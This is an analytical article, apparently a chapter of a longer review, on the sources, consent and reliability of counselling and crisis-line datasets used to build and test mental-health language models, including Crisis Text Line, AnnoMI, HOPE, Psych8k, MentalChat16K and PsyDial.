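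Some directors hoped that the stake in Loris would eventually fund the crisis line. Boyd, who now regrets the vote, hoped that Loris would teach more people to handle a crisis, so that fewer would need the line. That is a respectable reason to share data with a training company, but a weaker one to share it with a maker of customer-service software.

WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* argues that the focus on identifiable data missed the point. It asks whether people would keep texting if the service told them that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool. This thought experiment isn't evidence that anyone stayed away, but it identifies a harm that de-identification cannot prevent: people who distrust the service may not ask for help.

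### Can someone in crisis consent through a link?

Anyone who texts the service receives a link to its privacy policy and has to accept the policy to use the service. Trujillo treats this as consent and points out that the policy opens with a summary in plain language. Boyd, who had assumed that nobody in crisis would read the terms of service (ToS), writes that "A ToS is not consent."

Boyd is right if consent means an informed and free choice. The man may not open the link, and if he reads it and objects, he loses the help he came for. Some texters are children, and research rules are usually stricter for them. The same problem arises wherever companies train models on therapy records under general terms of service.

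Supporters of the research argue more convincingly that some uses are acceptable without consent. American ethics boards often allow research on de-identified records without it. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues, replying to Reierson in *Authors' Reply* (2025), accept that the terms could have been simpler but say that review by these boards protected texters. Boyd goes further, arguing that it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors.

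That use is close to what the man wanted, since other people's conversations would have helped to train the volunteer who answered him. Developing customer-service software is not close to what he wanted. Academic research falls in between, so independent review of it matters a good deal. Pisani and colleagues say that nobody on the data advisory board knew about Loris.

Crisis Text Line could instead ask for research consent after the conversation, when the texter may be calmer and has already received help. But most people would probably not reply.

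The data also includes the volunteers' messages. Trujillo says the volunteers accepted a general policy that disclosed research use. Reierson disputes that this amounted to informed consent.

### The policy since the affair

Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, says the service keeps a record of each conversation and may automatically receive the texter's phone number and IP address. According to the service's *Your Digital Rights*, its research database is de-identified, and texters can have their data deleted by texting "DELETE". The deletion right covers "identifiable data", so it may not extend to copies already in the research database.

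Academic partners still need approval from their own ethics boards, and since 2023 a board has also overseen the organisation's in-house research. Trujillo says that Crisis Text Line does not commercialise personal data. That promise is narrower than the one made in 2016, which ruled out any commercial use. The agreement with Loris would not have broken the newer promise, because Loris received de-identified transcripts.

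### EMPATH: tracking grief message by message

Researchers continue to use the messages to test AI. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names Crisis Text Line as the source of 2,478 conversations that volunteers had tagged as being about grief. The researchers selected only conversations in which the texter had identified as Black or African American in the survey afterwards, so the service could also have asked everyone in the dataset about research at that point.

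Crisis Text Line de-identified the conversations before the team saw them, and the team signed a data use agreement. To keep the messages private, the team ran a small Llama model with about 3 billion parameters on its own secure computers and sent no messages to an outside AI service. Larger commercial models might have labelled the messages better.

Social-work researchers developed the 37 emotion labels, such as "numbness" and "longing", from a close reading of 100 of the conversations. The model assigned one label to each message, using some of the earlier messages as context. The team then classified the labels as positive, negative or neutral.

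About 91% of conversations began with a negative message from the texter, and 71% ended with a positive one. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time and positive 15% of the time. "Hopeless" was the most common label for texters, at 25%, but "hopeful" came third, at 13%. The team sorted the conversations by how the texter's distress changed and found five patterns of nearly equal size, ranging from early relief to distress that never eased.

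Some of EMPATH's positive endings may only reflect politeness. Althoff and colleagues had already found that texters' language became more positive at the very end of a conversation even when they did not feel better, probably because people thank whoever has tried to help.

The persistence of distress may be partly a product of the method. The model labelled each message slightly more accurately without the earlier ones, but the team included them because this gave more coherent sequences. After several hopeless messages, the model may be more likely to label the next one hopeless. Human labels were also scarce, covering 474 texter messages and only 19 volunteer messages, while the model labelled over 56,000 volunteer messages.

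The model sometimes mislabelled texts in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use. One texter wrote about being alone and hiding pain from the children, and said that only a son understood. The model labelled this "hopeful". Gong and colleagues argue that such errors don't change the overall patterns, because a classifier identified only about 6% of texts as most likely to be in this variety, but they warn that the labels on those texts are probably unreliable.

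The team also found that texters' distress tended to fall after volunteers gave information or suggestions and to rise slightly after questions. A good question may lead someone to describe something painful, and volunteers may wait to offer advice until the texter is calmer, so this does not mean that volunteers should ask fewer questions.

Gong and colleagues also compared the real conversations with ones that three language models had generated without seeing any Crisis Text Line data. The synthetic texters moved directly from a negative to a positive message 10% of the time, compared with 15% for the real texters. The volunteers differed too. In one real conversation, a volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people in similar situations. In the synthetic example, the volunteer suggested a national crisis line or the emergency room, and the texter replied that it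 probably wouldn't get that bad. Gong and colleagues later extended the comparison to other synthetic datasets in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*.

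## Transcripts of spoken sessions: a subscription library and training videos

Therapy is usually spoken, so a transcript requires a recording, someone to transcribe it and a client who agrees to both. Few transcripts leave the clinic. Some researchers use Alexander Street, an academic publisher that sells libraries access to thousands of transcripts, mainly of real therapy. Others have transcribed counselling videos from YouTube and Vimeo. AnnoMI and HOPE, two datasets made from such videos, are much easier to obtain than Alexander Street's transcripts, but AnnoMI's clients were performing, and HOPE's may have been.

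### What the library contains

Alexander Street's 2014 brochure *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Series* advertises 4,000 transcripts in two volumes. Alexander Street has also given the total as more than 4,500 and, in another brochure, as 6,000. The first volume came out around 2008, so many of its sessions are probably at least 18 years old. The second has almost 2,000 sessions, all from 2012 or later. All the sessions on sale in 2014 took place before ChatGPT existed, so none of those clients had first discussed their problems with it, as a client today might.

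Some of the transcripts do not record treatment. McAuliffe's (2008) white paper for the publishers, *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts, Client Narratives, and Reference Works*, describes a mixture of "actual and training sessions". Leading theorists conducted some of them, and others came from DVDs and conference presentations. The 2014 brochure calls all 4,000 transcripts real, so a researcher who wants only clients in treatment should check the source of each one.

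Each transcript comes with the year, the type of therapy, the client's gender, age range, marital status and sexual orientation, and the therapist's gender, experience and education. A typical entry in Alexander Street's *Browse Psychotherapy Collection* lists Client "A", who saw an anonymous male therapist on 16 November 2012 about his anxieties and problems adjusting at work.

The transcribers kept much of what software tends to leave out. In the 2014 brochure's sample, a client who worries about unlocked doors pauses repeatedly and abandons sentences, and the transcriber marks where the recording becomes inaudible. A researcher could use transcripts like this to study hesitation like that of the man in the parked car.

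### What the clients agreed to

Alexander Street says that practising therapists supplied the transcripts, and that all the transcripts follow the American Psychological Association's guidelines on use and anonymity and comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Its brochures do not explain what the therapists told their clients, or whether the clients knew that a publisher would sell their words. Complying with HIPAA does not show that the clients knew, because the law lets clinics share properly de-identified records without the patient's permission.

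Removing names also does not always hide people's identities. The client in the advertising brochure's sample says that a man stabbed someone he worked with and might have the police after him again. Anyone who knew about the stabbing could recognise the people involved.

Libraries subscribe to the transcripts or buy permanent access. According to its *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts Volume I* page, Montana State University Library limits access to the campus network and the university's proxy server. University of Edinburgh Library's *Counseling and Psychotherapy Transcripts* page listed the library's subscription as expiring on 31 July 2024. When a subscription lapses, researchers at that university may no longer be able to check their earlier results.

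In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the licence as covering research, education and other strictly noncommercial purposes that do not involve public performance. They took this to allow automatic analysis, and sent the transcripts to commercial language models for scoring. They add that the service they used does not train its models on what customers submit, so the transcripts did not become training data through their study.

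That reasoning suggests the team wanted to avoid training, but it does not show that the licence forbids it. An academic who wants to fine-tune a model on the transcripts should ask the library what its contract says about text mining and AI. A company that wants to build a commercial chatbot would need a different agreement.

### A study of 1,610 sessions with 37 clients

Chen and colleagues examined whether clients open up more after a therapist shows empathy or asks them to say more. They kept only one-to-one sessions, which left 1,610 sessions with 37 clients, an average of more than 43 per client.

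Language models scored the transcripts for empathy using EPITOME, the scheme that Sharma and colleagues had designed for written peer support. The team added reflection, in which a therapist restates or builds on what the client has said. The models also rated how much personal information the client disclosed, how strongly the client expressed each of nine emotions, and how good the rapport was in each session.

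To check the scores, 27 students with some training in psychology rated samples of the same material. Agreement between the models and the students ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The team used Gemini 3.5 Flash for the emotions because GPT-4o mini had been poor at rating fear, anxiety and depression. They chose Gemini based on its results on the same samples, where it had done best, so the reported agreement for emotions is probably slightly too high.

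The team then fitted a model to 119,233 client turns. For disclosure, it has this form:

disclosure = b₁ × empathy + b₂ × exploration + b₃ × rapport + b₄ × log(session number) + error

The empathy and exploration scores come from the therapist's turn just before the client speaks, and the rapport score comes from the previous session. The team fitted similar equations for the client's emotions. In the table, 0.086 means that when the therapist's score was one standard deviation higher, the client's was 0.086 standard deviations higher.

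| What the client expressed next | Therapist's empathy | Therapist's exploration | Rapport in the previous session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal disclosure | 0.086 | 0.086 | −0.003 (not significant) |
| Sadness, anxiety, fear or depression | 0.118 | 0.078 | −0.017 (not significant) |
| Anger, contempt or disgust | 0.020 | −0.011 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 | −0.041 | 0.017 |

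Clients disclosed more after empathy or exploration, and expressed more sadness and anxiety. The effects are tiny. An association of 0.086 on its own would explain less than 1% of the variation in disclosure. Chen and colleagues say practical use would require stronger evidence.

The direction of cause is also uncertain because the equation leaves out what the client said just before the therapist spoke. A client who has begun to describe a death will probably receive some empathy, and will probably keep describing the death whatever the therapist says. A simple test of this explanation would be to add the client's previous turn to the equation.

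The study may have found no effect of rapport because a language model judged rapport from the transcript, and earlier research found that an observer's view of the relationship differs a good deal from the client's own. The study had only 37 clients, so its results are better evidence of what happens within a long course of therapy than of how people in general respond. The team could not compare groups of clients and did not know which sessions shared a therapist.

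### AnnoMI: permission for 119 videos

In *Anno-MI* (2022), Wu, Balloccu and colleagues introduced 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing (MI) with expert labels. They wanted a dataset that anyone could use, but privacy rules made this almost impossible with real sessions. They therefore searched YouTube and Vimeo for demonstrations, using phrases such as "good MI" and "bad MI", and found 346 videos.

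The AnnoMI team asked the owners for permission to transcribe the videos, analyse them and publish the results. It used only the 119 videos whose owners agreed, and also obtained consent from the people on screen where applicable. Most makers of forum datasets have not asked the people whose words they use. AnnoMI is in the public domain, so both companies and universities may use it freely.

Of the 133 conversations, 110 demonstrate good motivational interviewing and 23 demonstrate bad. The team took these labels from the videos' titles and descriptions, which is reasonable for a title like "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing". Bad examples were rarer online, and the owners of those videos were less likely to reply or agree to the team's request.

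A professional service transcribed the videos, keeping sounds such as "hmm", noting laughter and leaving out narration. An older dataset used automatic captions for 42 of the same videos, with many wrong words and some lines credited to the wrong speaker. The conversations in AnnoMI average about 73 utterances, many of them very short. The videos last seven minutes on average, much shorter than an ordinary session.

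### What the labels record

Ten experienced practitioners of motivational interviewing labelled the transcripts. They gave each therapist utterance one main label: question, reflection, input (information, advice, options or goal-setting) or other. They labelled each client utterance as change talk (favouring change), sustain talk (favouring staying the same) or neutral talk (favouring neither).

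The table shows how this would work in an invented exchange with the man in the parked car. The lines are in speaking order.

| Words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What would be different if you went straight in?" | Therapist: question | It invites him to describe the change himself |
| "I'd eat with my wife, for once." | Client: change talk | He gives his own reason to change |
| "You miss her, and she's only the other side of the door." | Therapist: reflection | It adds a meaning that he had only implied |
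| "Yeah, but it's the only quiet I get." | Client: sustain talk | He gives a reason to keep sitting in the car |
| "Some people find it helps to set a timer." | Therapist: input | It offers advice |
| "Mm-hm." | Client: neutral talk | It commits him to nothing |

To measure agreement, the team gave seven transcripts to all ten practitioners without telling them which seven it would compare. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.74 for the therapist labels and 0.47 for the client labels. Client utterances are harder to label because their meaning depends more on context. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI* gives the example of "Yeah", which is neutral in reply to "So you work out every day?" but change talk in reply to "Don't you ever wish things were different?"

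That paper, *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023), is a longer account by the same team. It also reports how well the practitioners agreed on how often each label occurred in a session. This agreement was about 0.9 for change and sustain talk and nearly 1 for the therapist labels. But these figures are for the average of ten people's counts, and only one person labelled each of the other 126 transcripts. A single label on a client's line in AnnoMI is therefore often one expert's opinion, which other experts could dispute.

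### HOPE: 212 videos with unidentified clients

*Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations* (Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues, 2021) describes HOPE, a dataset of about 12,900 utterances from 212 counselling videos on YouTube, an average of about 61 per session. The videos cover several kinds of therapy, including cognitive behavioural, child and family therapy. The team transcribed them with software and then corrected spelling and grammatical mistakes, which may have repaired sentences that clients actually left broken.

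The team replaced the speakers' names with invented ones. Its paper does not mention asking the owners of the videos for permission. The team released part of the dataset publicly.

HOPE's twelve labels record what an utterance does in the conversation, such as greeting someone, requesting information or answering no. They are unrelated to motivational interviewing, and they show when a therapist asked a question but not whether the question was good. Three linguists labelled the utterances, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.72.

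The HOPE team found, as the AnnoMI team did, that labelling depends on context. A standard language model given each utterance alone had an F1 score of 0.44. The team's own program, which also took into account the earlier conversation and who was speaking, scored 0.60.

### Which clients are real?

AnnoMI's creators write that its transcripts are of "MI demonstrations instead of real therapy sessions". Gong and colleagues therefore correctly describe them as performed, and the table in which Ting and colleagues list "real clients" is wrong.

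It is harder to tell whether the sessions in HOPE are real or acted. Malhotra and colleagues call the people in it patients and say that most are based in the United States, but they do not say whether any of them are acting. They turned to YouTube because public recordings of counselling are so hard to find, which makes it unlikely that they found 212 real ones there. Their examples also sound staged. When a therapist asks one woman about her mood, she replies that she has lost her job and adds, "I'm seeing you because I have a drinking problem." Her therapist would presumably know this already, so the line seems meant for viewers.

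Many of HOPE's sessions are therefore probably demonstrations. Some may be real, since clients occasionally agree to appear in public recordings. A researcher who needs to know which are real would have to trace each video and check it.

Other researchers have been less cautious. *Response-act Guided Reinforced Dialogue Generation for Mental Health Counseling* (2023) used HOPE to train a system that writes counselling replies, and describes it only as sessions between therapists and clients. *MyMentorLLM* (2026), a study of simulated patients for training therapists, calls it "real clinical dialogue" and uses it as the human reference for the emotions that patients and therapists express. It treats the comparison as only qualitative because HOPE is in English, while the simulations were in Italian, and because HOPE mixes clients with different problems. Another reason for caution is that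 the patients in HOPE may have been acting in training videos, so a simulated patient who matched them might not express emotions as a real patient would.

The mistake matters less in Ting and colleagues' study because they were examining the people who give support. They found that human supporters changed roles from one turn to the next 62% of the time, for example from reflecting to advising, while AI systems talking to people did so 36% of the time. Still, they found more reflecting in motivational interviewing, and videos made to teach reflection are likely to contain a lot of it, while therapists in ordinary sessions may reflect less.

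*VERVE* (2023), a study of rewriting counsellors' replies as reflections, misstates where AnnoMI's videos came from. It names educational sources such as Alexander Street, but the AnnoMI paper mentions Alexander Street only as an example of a source whose transcripts are not freely available. A reader who relied on *VERVE* might think that AnnoMI contained sessions with clients in treatment.

A paper can easily disclose that its sessions are performed. *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS* (2025) presents a dataset of Spanish videos from YouTube and states that they show demonstrations by professional counsellors and role-play by psychology students. The search terms included the Spanish for "role playing".

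### Recognising a counsellor's techniques

Performed sessions are well suited to training a program to recognise counselling techniques, because the therapist in a demonstration still asks questions and reflects back what the client says, even if a colleague is playing the client. The table shows how often each behaviour occurs in AnnoMI.

| Share of the speaker's utterances | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations |
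|---|---|---|
| Therapist reflects | 28% | 7% |
| Therapist asks a question | 28% | 32% |
| Therapist gives information or advice | 11% | 33% |
| Client argues for change | 25% | 17% |
| Client argues against change | 11% | 15% |

When a client resisted change, therapists in the good examples most often reflected the resistance back, while those in the bad examples usually gave more advice. The bad examples are especially useful because no ethics board would let a therapist produce them by deliberately treating a real client badly.

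AnnoMI's makers trained several programs to label single utterances. The best used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and averaged an F1 score of about 0.72 on therapist utterances and 0.55 on client utterances. The team then tested the programs on a topic missing from their training data, such as smoking. The therapist score stayed about the same, while the client score fell by up to 0.05 on two of the three topics. So a program that learned to spot reflections in conversations about alcohol could also spot them in conversations about smoking.

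A program trained on demonstration sessions might do less well in a clinic. Therapists in demonstrations often use textbook phrases such as "it sounds like", and their good and bad techniques may be easier to tell apart than in ordinary practice. A developer should test the program on real sessions before using it to grade therapists.

### Why performed clients are poor evidence about real ones

In AnnoMI's good demonstrations, change talk rises to about 40% of the client's utterances by the end of the session, and sustain talk falls to about 7%. Motivational interviewing is supposed to have this effect, and people make such videos to show that it does. The person playing the client usually knows how the session is supposed to end, so the trend is not evidence that reflection persuades real drinkers to stop.

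AnnoMI's makers asked their ten practitioners whether the dialogues resembled real motivational interviewing, and six replied. Five agreed at least somewhat that the therapists did, but only four said so of the clients. The team concludes that the dataset captures real practice sufficiently, but six replies are too few for much confidence.

Performed sessions also cannot show how often clients disclose suicidal thoughts or other risks, because whoever planned the video decided what the client would disclose. Counting these disclosures would only measure what trainers like to teach. In AnnoMI, 28 of the 133 conversations are about drinking less and 21 about giving up smoking. A test set built from AnnoMI would have the same mix of topics, which probably differs from what people bring to a chatbot.

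Another problem is that actors may not speak the way people in distress do. An actor can pause and say "um", but the hesitation is either scripted or improvised by someone with nothing to hide. Later processing can remove even these hesitations. *VERVE* deleted fillers such as "um" from AnnoMI's transcripts and dropped client utterances of fewer than 16 words.

These limits matter most when researchers use the transcripts to build simulated clients. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) used AnnoMI and the older captioned dataset both to create such clients and to check them. A good match would show that the simulated clients behave like performers. Because the two datasets share 42 videos, researchers who combine them need to remove the duplicates.

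*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) acknowledges that AnnoMI's sessions are between actors and not "real", but uses 86 of them because the clients behave consistently with their profiles. This is a fair way to test whether a simulated client stays consistent with its profile, though it does not test whether a real client would talk that way.

### A benchmark of "realistic" conversations

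*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, introduces CareBench-CBT, a benchmark for cognitive behavioural therapy. Its developers criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on synthetic or poorly checked data and for testing single answers instead of whole conversations. CareBench-CBT includes thousands of questions selected by experts, as well as longer dialogues that follow the formal structure of a therapy session.

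The paper's abstract calls these dialogues "realistic" and the benchmark "clinically validated", but it does not say that the dialogues come from recorded sessions. A benchmark of invented dialogues could fit both descriptions. Until the source of the dialogues is clear, CareBench-CBT is best treated as a test of therapeutic skill, not as a sample of real therapy.

The developers tested 18 models. The models scored well on public questions but worse when experts reworded them, which suggests that they had partly learned the original wording. The models also struggled to reason about case descriptions and did much worse than human counsellors in conversation. In CounselBench, professionals had preferred models' single replies to therapists'. The two results are compatible because writing one good reply does not require remembering what a client said half an hour earlier.

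The developers gave the models a memory that stores an overall description of the client and a summary of each part of the conversation. This made sessions more coherent and replies faster, without further training. All 18 models predate today's strongest ones, so the gap between models and counsellors may now be smaller.

### Recording real clients with their consent

Researchers can also record therapy themselves. *CUEMPATHY* (2024) describes 428 counselling sessions with 40 trainee therapists in Hong Kong between November 2017 and October 2019. The clients were adults who came for reduced-fee therapy with concerns such as stress, careers and relationships. Each client and trainee gave informed consent. The dataset contains 156 of the sessions, four from each of 39 therapist-client pairs.

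These clients spoke about their own troubles and knew about the research. Neither AnnoMI nor HOPE has this combination, and Alexander Street does not document it. But the group is much smaller and narrower. All of the clients spoke Cantonese, their therapists were still in training, and a telephone screening before counselling may have excluded the people at greatest risk.

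## Psych8k, MentalChat16K and PsyDial: real sessions rewritten by language models

Some teams keep their counselling sessions private and release data that a language model has made from them. *ChatCounselor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to condense English sessions into single exchanges, which form the Psych8k dataset. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased sessions with caregivers of patients in palliative or hospice care and added a larger set of synthetic exchanges. *PsyDial* (Qiu and Lan, 2025) replaced everything clients had typed on a Chinese counselling platform with lines written by a model.

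| | Psych8k | MentalChat16K | PsyDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real source | 260 hour-long recordings | 378 session transcripts | 2,382 typed sessions |
| What help-seekers agreed to | Not stated | Taking part in a clinical trial | Use under the platform's informed-consent rules |
| Model that rewrote the client | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
| What the team released | 8,187 question-and-answer pairs | 6,338 paraphrased pairs and 9,775 synthetic ones | 2,382 dialogues |
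| Real material | Every pair comes from a session, in GPT-4's wording | 39% of pairs come from sessions, in Mistral's wording | Some counsellor turns, but no client turns |

None of the three papers names a licence where it describes the release, and the Hugging Face page of EmoCareAI, the non-profit that publishes Psych8k, doesn't name one either. Developers should check the terms on each dataset's own page.

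### Psych8k: ten rounds of talk in one exchange

Accredited counsellors supplied the recordings, which cover problems such as anxiety, depression, stress and relationships. Liu and colleagues chose sessions over online answers because online answers tend to give advice immediately. But the raw transcripts were too fragmented to train on, and in some exchanges the speakers only made sounds.

GPT-4 first extracted the conversation from the transcripts, deleted real names and cut the text into pieces of ten rounds. It then turned each piece into one description by the client and one reply by the counsellor, each longer than 50 words. This produced about 31 pairs per recording.

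GPT-4's instructions for the second step also included rules for how a counsellor should behave. The counsellor could ask one further question if the client sounded worried, but none if the client felt better. Liu and colleagues write that their model learned counselling techniques naturally from dialogue, but it may have learned some of them from these rules.

GPT-4 also had to skip any words that might trigger OpenAI's content policy. In a counselling session, those could be words about suicide or abuse. The paper does not report how much text this removed.

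The paper prints one example before and after rewriting. In the original, a client called Sara has lost a baby. She feels guilty about upsetting her husband and does not want to burden him with her feelings. When the therapist asks about other treatments, she says she doesn't want written homework, and that she doesn't want medication because she hopes to conceive again. The rewritten version keeps her guilt and her hope of conceiving but omits the homework and her wish not to burden her husband.

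The rewrite also changes the order of the exchange. In the session, the therapist asked about medication and Sara refused it. In the rewritten pair, she refuses it first, and the counsellor then asks whether she is open to combining therapy with medication, "taking your desire to conceive again into account". A model trained on this pair learns to suggest something the client has just ruled out.

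Even Sara's original lines are unusually tidy. She never hesitates, and she says an earlier depression lasted four to six weeks. GPT-4 may already have cleaned this text in its first step, or the recording may have been a demonstration. Liu and colleagues call the recordings real-life counselling but do not say what the clients agreed to. They also instructed GPT-4 to delete names, which suggests that some names were still in the transcripts when the team sent them to OpenAI.

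### ChatCounselor's scores

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Psych8k and named the result ChatCounselor. GPT-4 compared ChatCounselor's answers to 229 questions with those of other models, judging seven skills such as reflecting and asking for relevant information. It preferred ChatCounselor to four other open models of similar size. The original Vicuna came close to ChatCounselor on direct advice and self-disclosure, but reflected less and asked fewer questions.

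ChatGPT still scored higher than ChatCounselor. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the judge, GPT-4, rating long answers and lists of suggestions more highly. But GPT-4 also wrote ChatCounselor's training text, so its scores may have been biased towards ChatCounselor over the other open models.

Xu and colleagues later tested the same model under its other name, ChatPsychiatrist. Four people ranked its answers against those of six other models, and its average rank was 5.74, where 7 is worst. Both versions of Samantha, a companion chatbot, did better.

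### MentalChat16K: caregivers and invented patients

The real part of MentalChat16K comes from a clinical trial of problem-solving therapy for people caring for hospice patients. A behavioural health coach met each caregiver for three sessions and an exit visit, in person or by video. Caregivers signed a consent form that set out the study's risks and benefits. Xu and colleagues asked the research group that ran the trial for permission to publish the paraphrases, but they do not say whether the caregivers knew that versions of their sessions would become public training data.

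The team ran a small open model, Mistral 7B, on its own machines to avoid sending the transcripts to a company. The model received one page of transcript at a time and turned it into a single exchange, so a page break could cut an answer in half. People then read the results and removed names, addresses, financial details and other identifying information.

The model's instructions described every speaker as caring for a dementia patient, although the trial was for caregivers of hospice patients generally. The model could easily have added dementia to the story of someone whose husband had cancer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing may have introduced small changes or inventions. Mentions of dementia may therefore be unreliable evidence of what these caregivers worry about.

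The caregivers were also a narrow group. Of the 421 who completed a survey, 415 were women, and about 88% were white.

GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic part. Its topics follow the proportions on CounselChat, so only 0.7% of the exchanges concern grief and loss. The prompt specified patient messages of at least 300 words that covered the patient's goals, feelings, triggers, life events and ways of coping, as well as the frequency, intensity and duration of symptoms. The invented CounselChat post by the man who sits in his parked car has much less detail, with only one habit, one death and a question.

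One table in the paper swaps the sizes of the dataset's two parts. The real part has 6,338 pairs, the only one of the two sizes that matches the average of 16.8 pairs per session.

### Which part trained better models

Xu and colleagues made three fine-tuned versions of each of seven open models, one trained on the paraphrased sessions, one on the synthetic exchanges and one on both. Each model then answered 200 questions from Reddit and another mental-health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers on seven qualities, and the four human raters ranked a sample of the answers. The table shows the results for one model, Mistral 7B v0.1.

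| Training data | Active listening, GPT-4 Turbo (1–10) | Active listening, Gemini Pro (1–10) | Average human rank (1 is best, 7 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.15 | 7.20 | 5.15 |
| Paraphrased sessions | 7.25 | 8.23 | 3.30 |
| Synthetic exchanges | 7.68 | 8.05 | 1.90 |
| Both | 7.56 | 8.11 | 2.60 |

Training on either the synthetic exchanges or the sessions usually helped. As judges, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always scored the models trained on synthetic exchanges higher, while Gemini Pro usually scored those trained on the sessions higher. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo was biased towards text that resembled the output of GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model.

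That cannot be the whole explanation, because the human raters had similar preferences. They ranked the synthetic version best for five of the seven models and the combined version best for the other two.

The experiment does not show that invented clients are better training material than real ones. The test questions came from public forums, whose subjects are much closer to the synthetic topics than to hospice care, so questions from hospice caregivers would have been a fairer test of the sessions. The raters were a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students with backgrounds in computing and medicine, and none was in the position of the person asking. Mistral had also already replaced the caregivers' wording, so the experiment was partly a comparison of two language models' prose.

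Xu and colleagues recommend handling the two parts separately and advise against using such models in practice for now.

### PsyDial: a new client for an old counsellor

PsyDial is based on sessions from Xinling, a dataset that Anqi Li, Lizhi Ma and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023). Xinling holds 2,382 typed sessions from one Chinese platform, averaging 38.7 turns each. Li, Ma and colleagues labelled 550 of them to study how clients react to what counsellors say. Qiu and Lan believe Xinling is the largest collection of real counselling conversations in Chinese. The full set is not public because of privacy concerns, but researchers can use PsyChat, a model trained on it.

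Qiu and Lan reasoned that most private information is in what the client types. Ordinary redaction software looks for names and places, and they knew of no software suited to counselling, so they decided to remove everything the client typed. Two counsellors first checked the counsellor's side and replaced names and ages with common ones. The method then has four steps.

1. Retrieve. A program compares everything the client typed with 5,016 long questions from PsyQA, the Chinese collection of public posts, and picks the three closest in meaning.
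2. Mask. The program blanks out every client turn.
3. Reconstruct. GPT-4o receives one of the posts and the counsellor's turns. Its instructions are to play the client and fill in the blanks without changing what the counsellor said. If the counsellor's text comes back less than 85% similar to the original, the program tries again, up to eight times in all. Doing this for each of the three posts gives three complete datasets.
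4. Refine. A model reads the version based on the closest post, finds counsellor turns that now sound abrupt and replaces them. It has to leave the client's turns alone.

This entirely invented example supposes that the man in the parked car was a client on the platform. The closest post comes from a woman whose father died last year and who argues with her mother. The rows are in speaking order.

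| Speaker | Original session | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | "still sitting in the car most nights. his jackets in the back" | "I avoid going home at weekends. Since Dad died, Mum and I just argue." | Unchanged |
| Counsellor | "You haven't moved the jacket." | Unchanged | "It sounds as if home is a painful place now." |
| Client | "no. if i take it in hes just gone" | "I keep his jacket because I'm afraid of forgetting him." | Unchanged |
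| Counsellor | "So the car is where he still is." | Unchanged | "Keeping the jacket helps you feel close to him." |

After step 3, the counsellor mentions a jacket and a car that the new client has said nothing about. GPT-4o has the counsellor's turns as input, so it adds a jacket to her story to make the conversation fit. Step 4 fixes the remaining inconsistencies and removes the counsellor's remark about the car, which was probably the best thing in the exchange.

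The same thing happens in one of Qiu and Lan's published examples. The counsellor remarks that the client still cannot refuse people. The new client has complained about false friends and awkwardness after arguments but has not mentioned refusing anyone. In the next turn, GPT-4o has the client explain that they are afraid to refuse. Step 4 then changes the counsellor's remark into a question about expressing dissatisfaction.

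The finished PsyDial dialogues average 37.8 turns, close to the original and far longer than SmileChat's. Refinement changed the counsellors' wording, raising their average turn from 24.3 to 31.1 characters and cutting the number of different words they use from about 25,100 to 16,400. A researcher who wants the counsellors' own wording would do better with another file that Qiu and Lan released, which contains the counsellor turns with the client's left blank.

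### Does anything private get through?

Qiu and Lan had experts compare 500 randomly chosen PsyDial dialogues with the originals, and the experts found no private content carried over. If they missed nothing, probably no more than about a dozen dialogues in the whole dataset contain private content from the originals.

How much that means depends on what counted as private. Under the guidelines, private information includes names, contact details, family matters and everything else a client disclosed in a session. By that broad definition, the published example seems to contain a leak. In the masked original, the counsellor quotes the client's belief that everyone who enters their life is necessary, and asks whether it came from relatives. In the finished dialogue, the new client says their family taught them that everyone we meet has significance. A real client's belief and its origin have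 therefore survived, even though every word that client typed was deleted. This would hardly identify anyone, so the experts may reasonably have let such details pass.

The method also creates a risk for people who posted on PsyQA. In the same example, the new client's second message is a long, rambling complaint that reads like an entire forum post pasted in, while the other messages are much shorter. If GPT-4o copied it from PsyQA, a reader might be able to trace the poster, as with SmileChat, even though that person had no connection with the counselling platform.

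Even so, of the two datasets, PsyDial protects its original clients much better than Psych8k protects its own. Qiu and Lan had ethics committee approval and sent GPT-4o only the masked sessions, as the platform's consent rules required.

### What the real client's words were worth

Qiu and Lan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, separately on the real sessions, on each of the three unrefined reconstructions and on PsyDial. They tested the resulting models on 101 dialogues from counselling textbooks. GPT-4o rated each reply, and a GPT-based judge chose between pairs of replies. The table leaves out ties.

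| Who wrote the reply | Overall rating (1–5) | Judge preferred the PsyDial model | Judge preferred this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on PsyDial | 3.55 | – | – |
| CPsyCounX, trained on dialogues made from counselling reports | 3.49 | 55.1% | 41.0% |
| Counsellors in the textbooks | 3.42 | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| PsyChat | 3.41 | 61.7% | 36.3% |
| Model trained on the real sessions | 3.38 | 59.5% | 35.9% |
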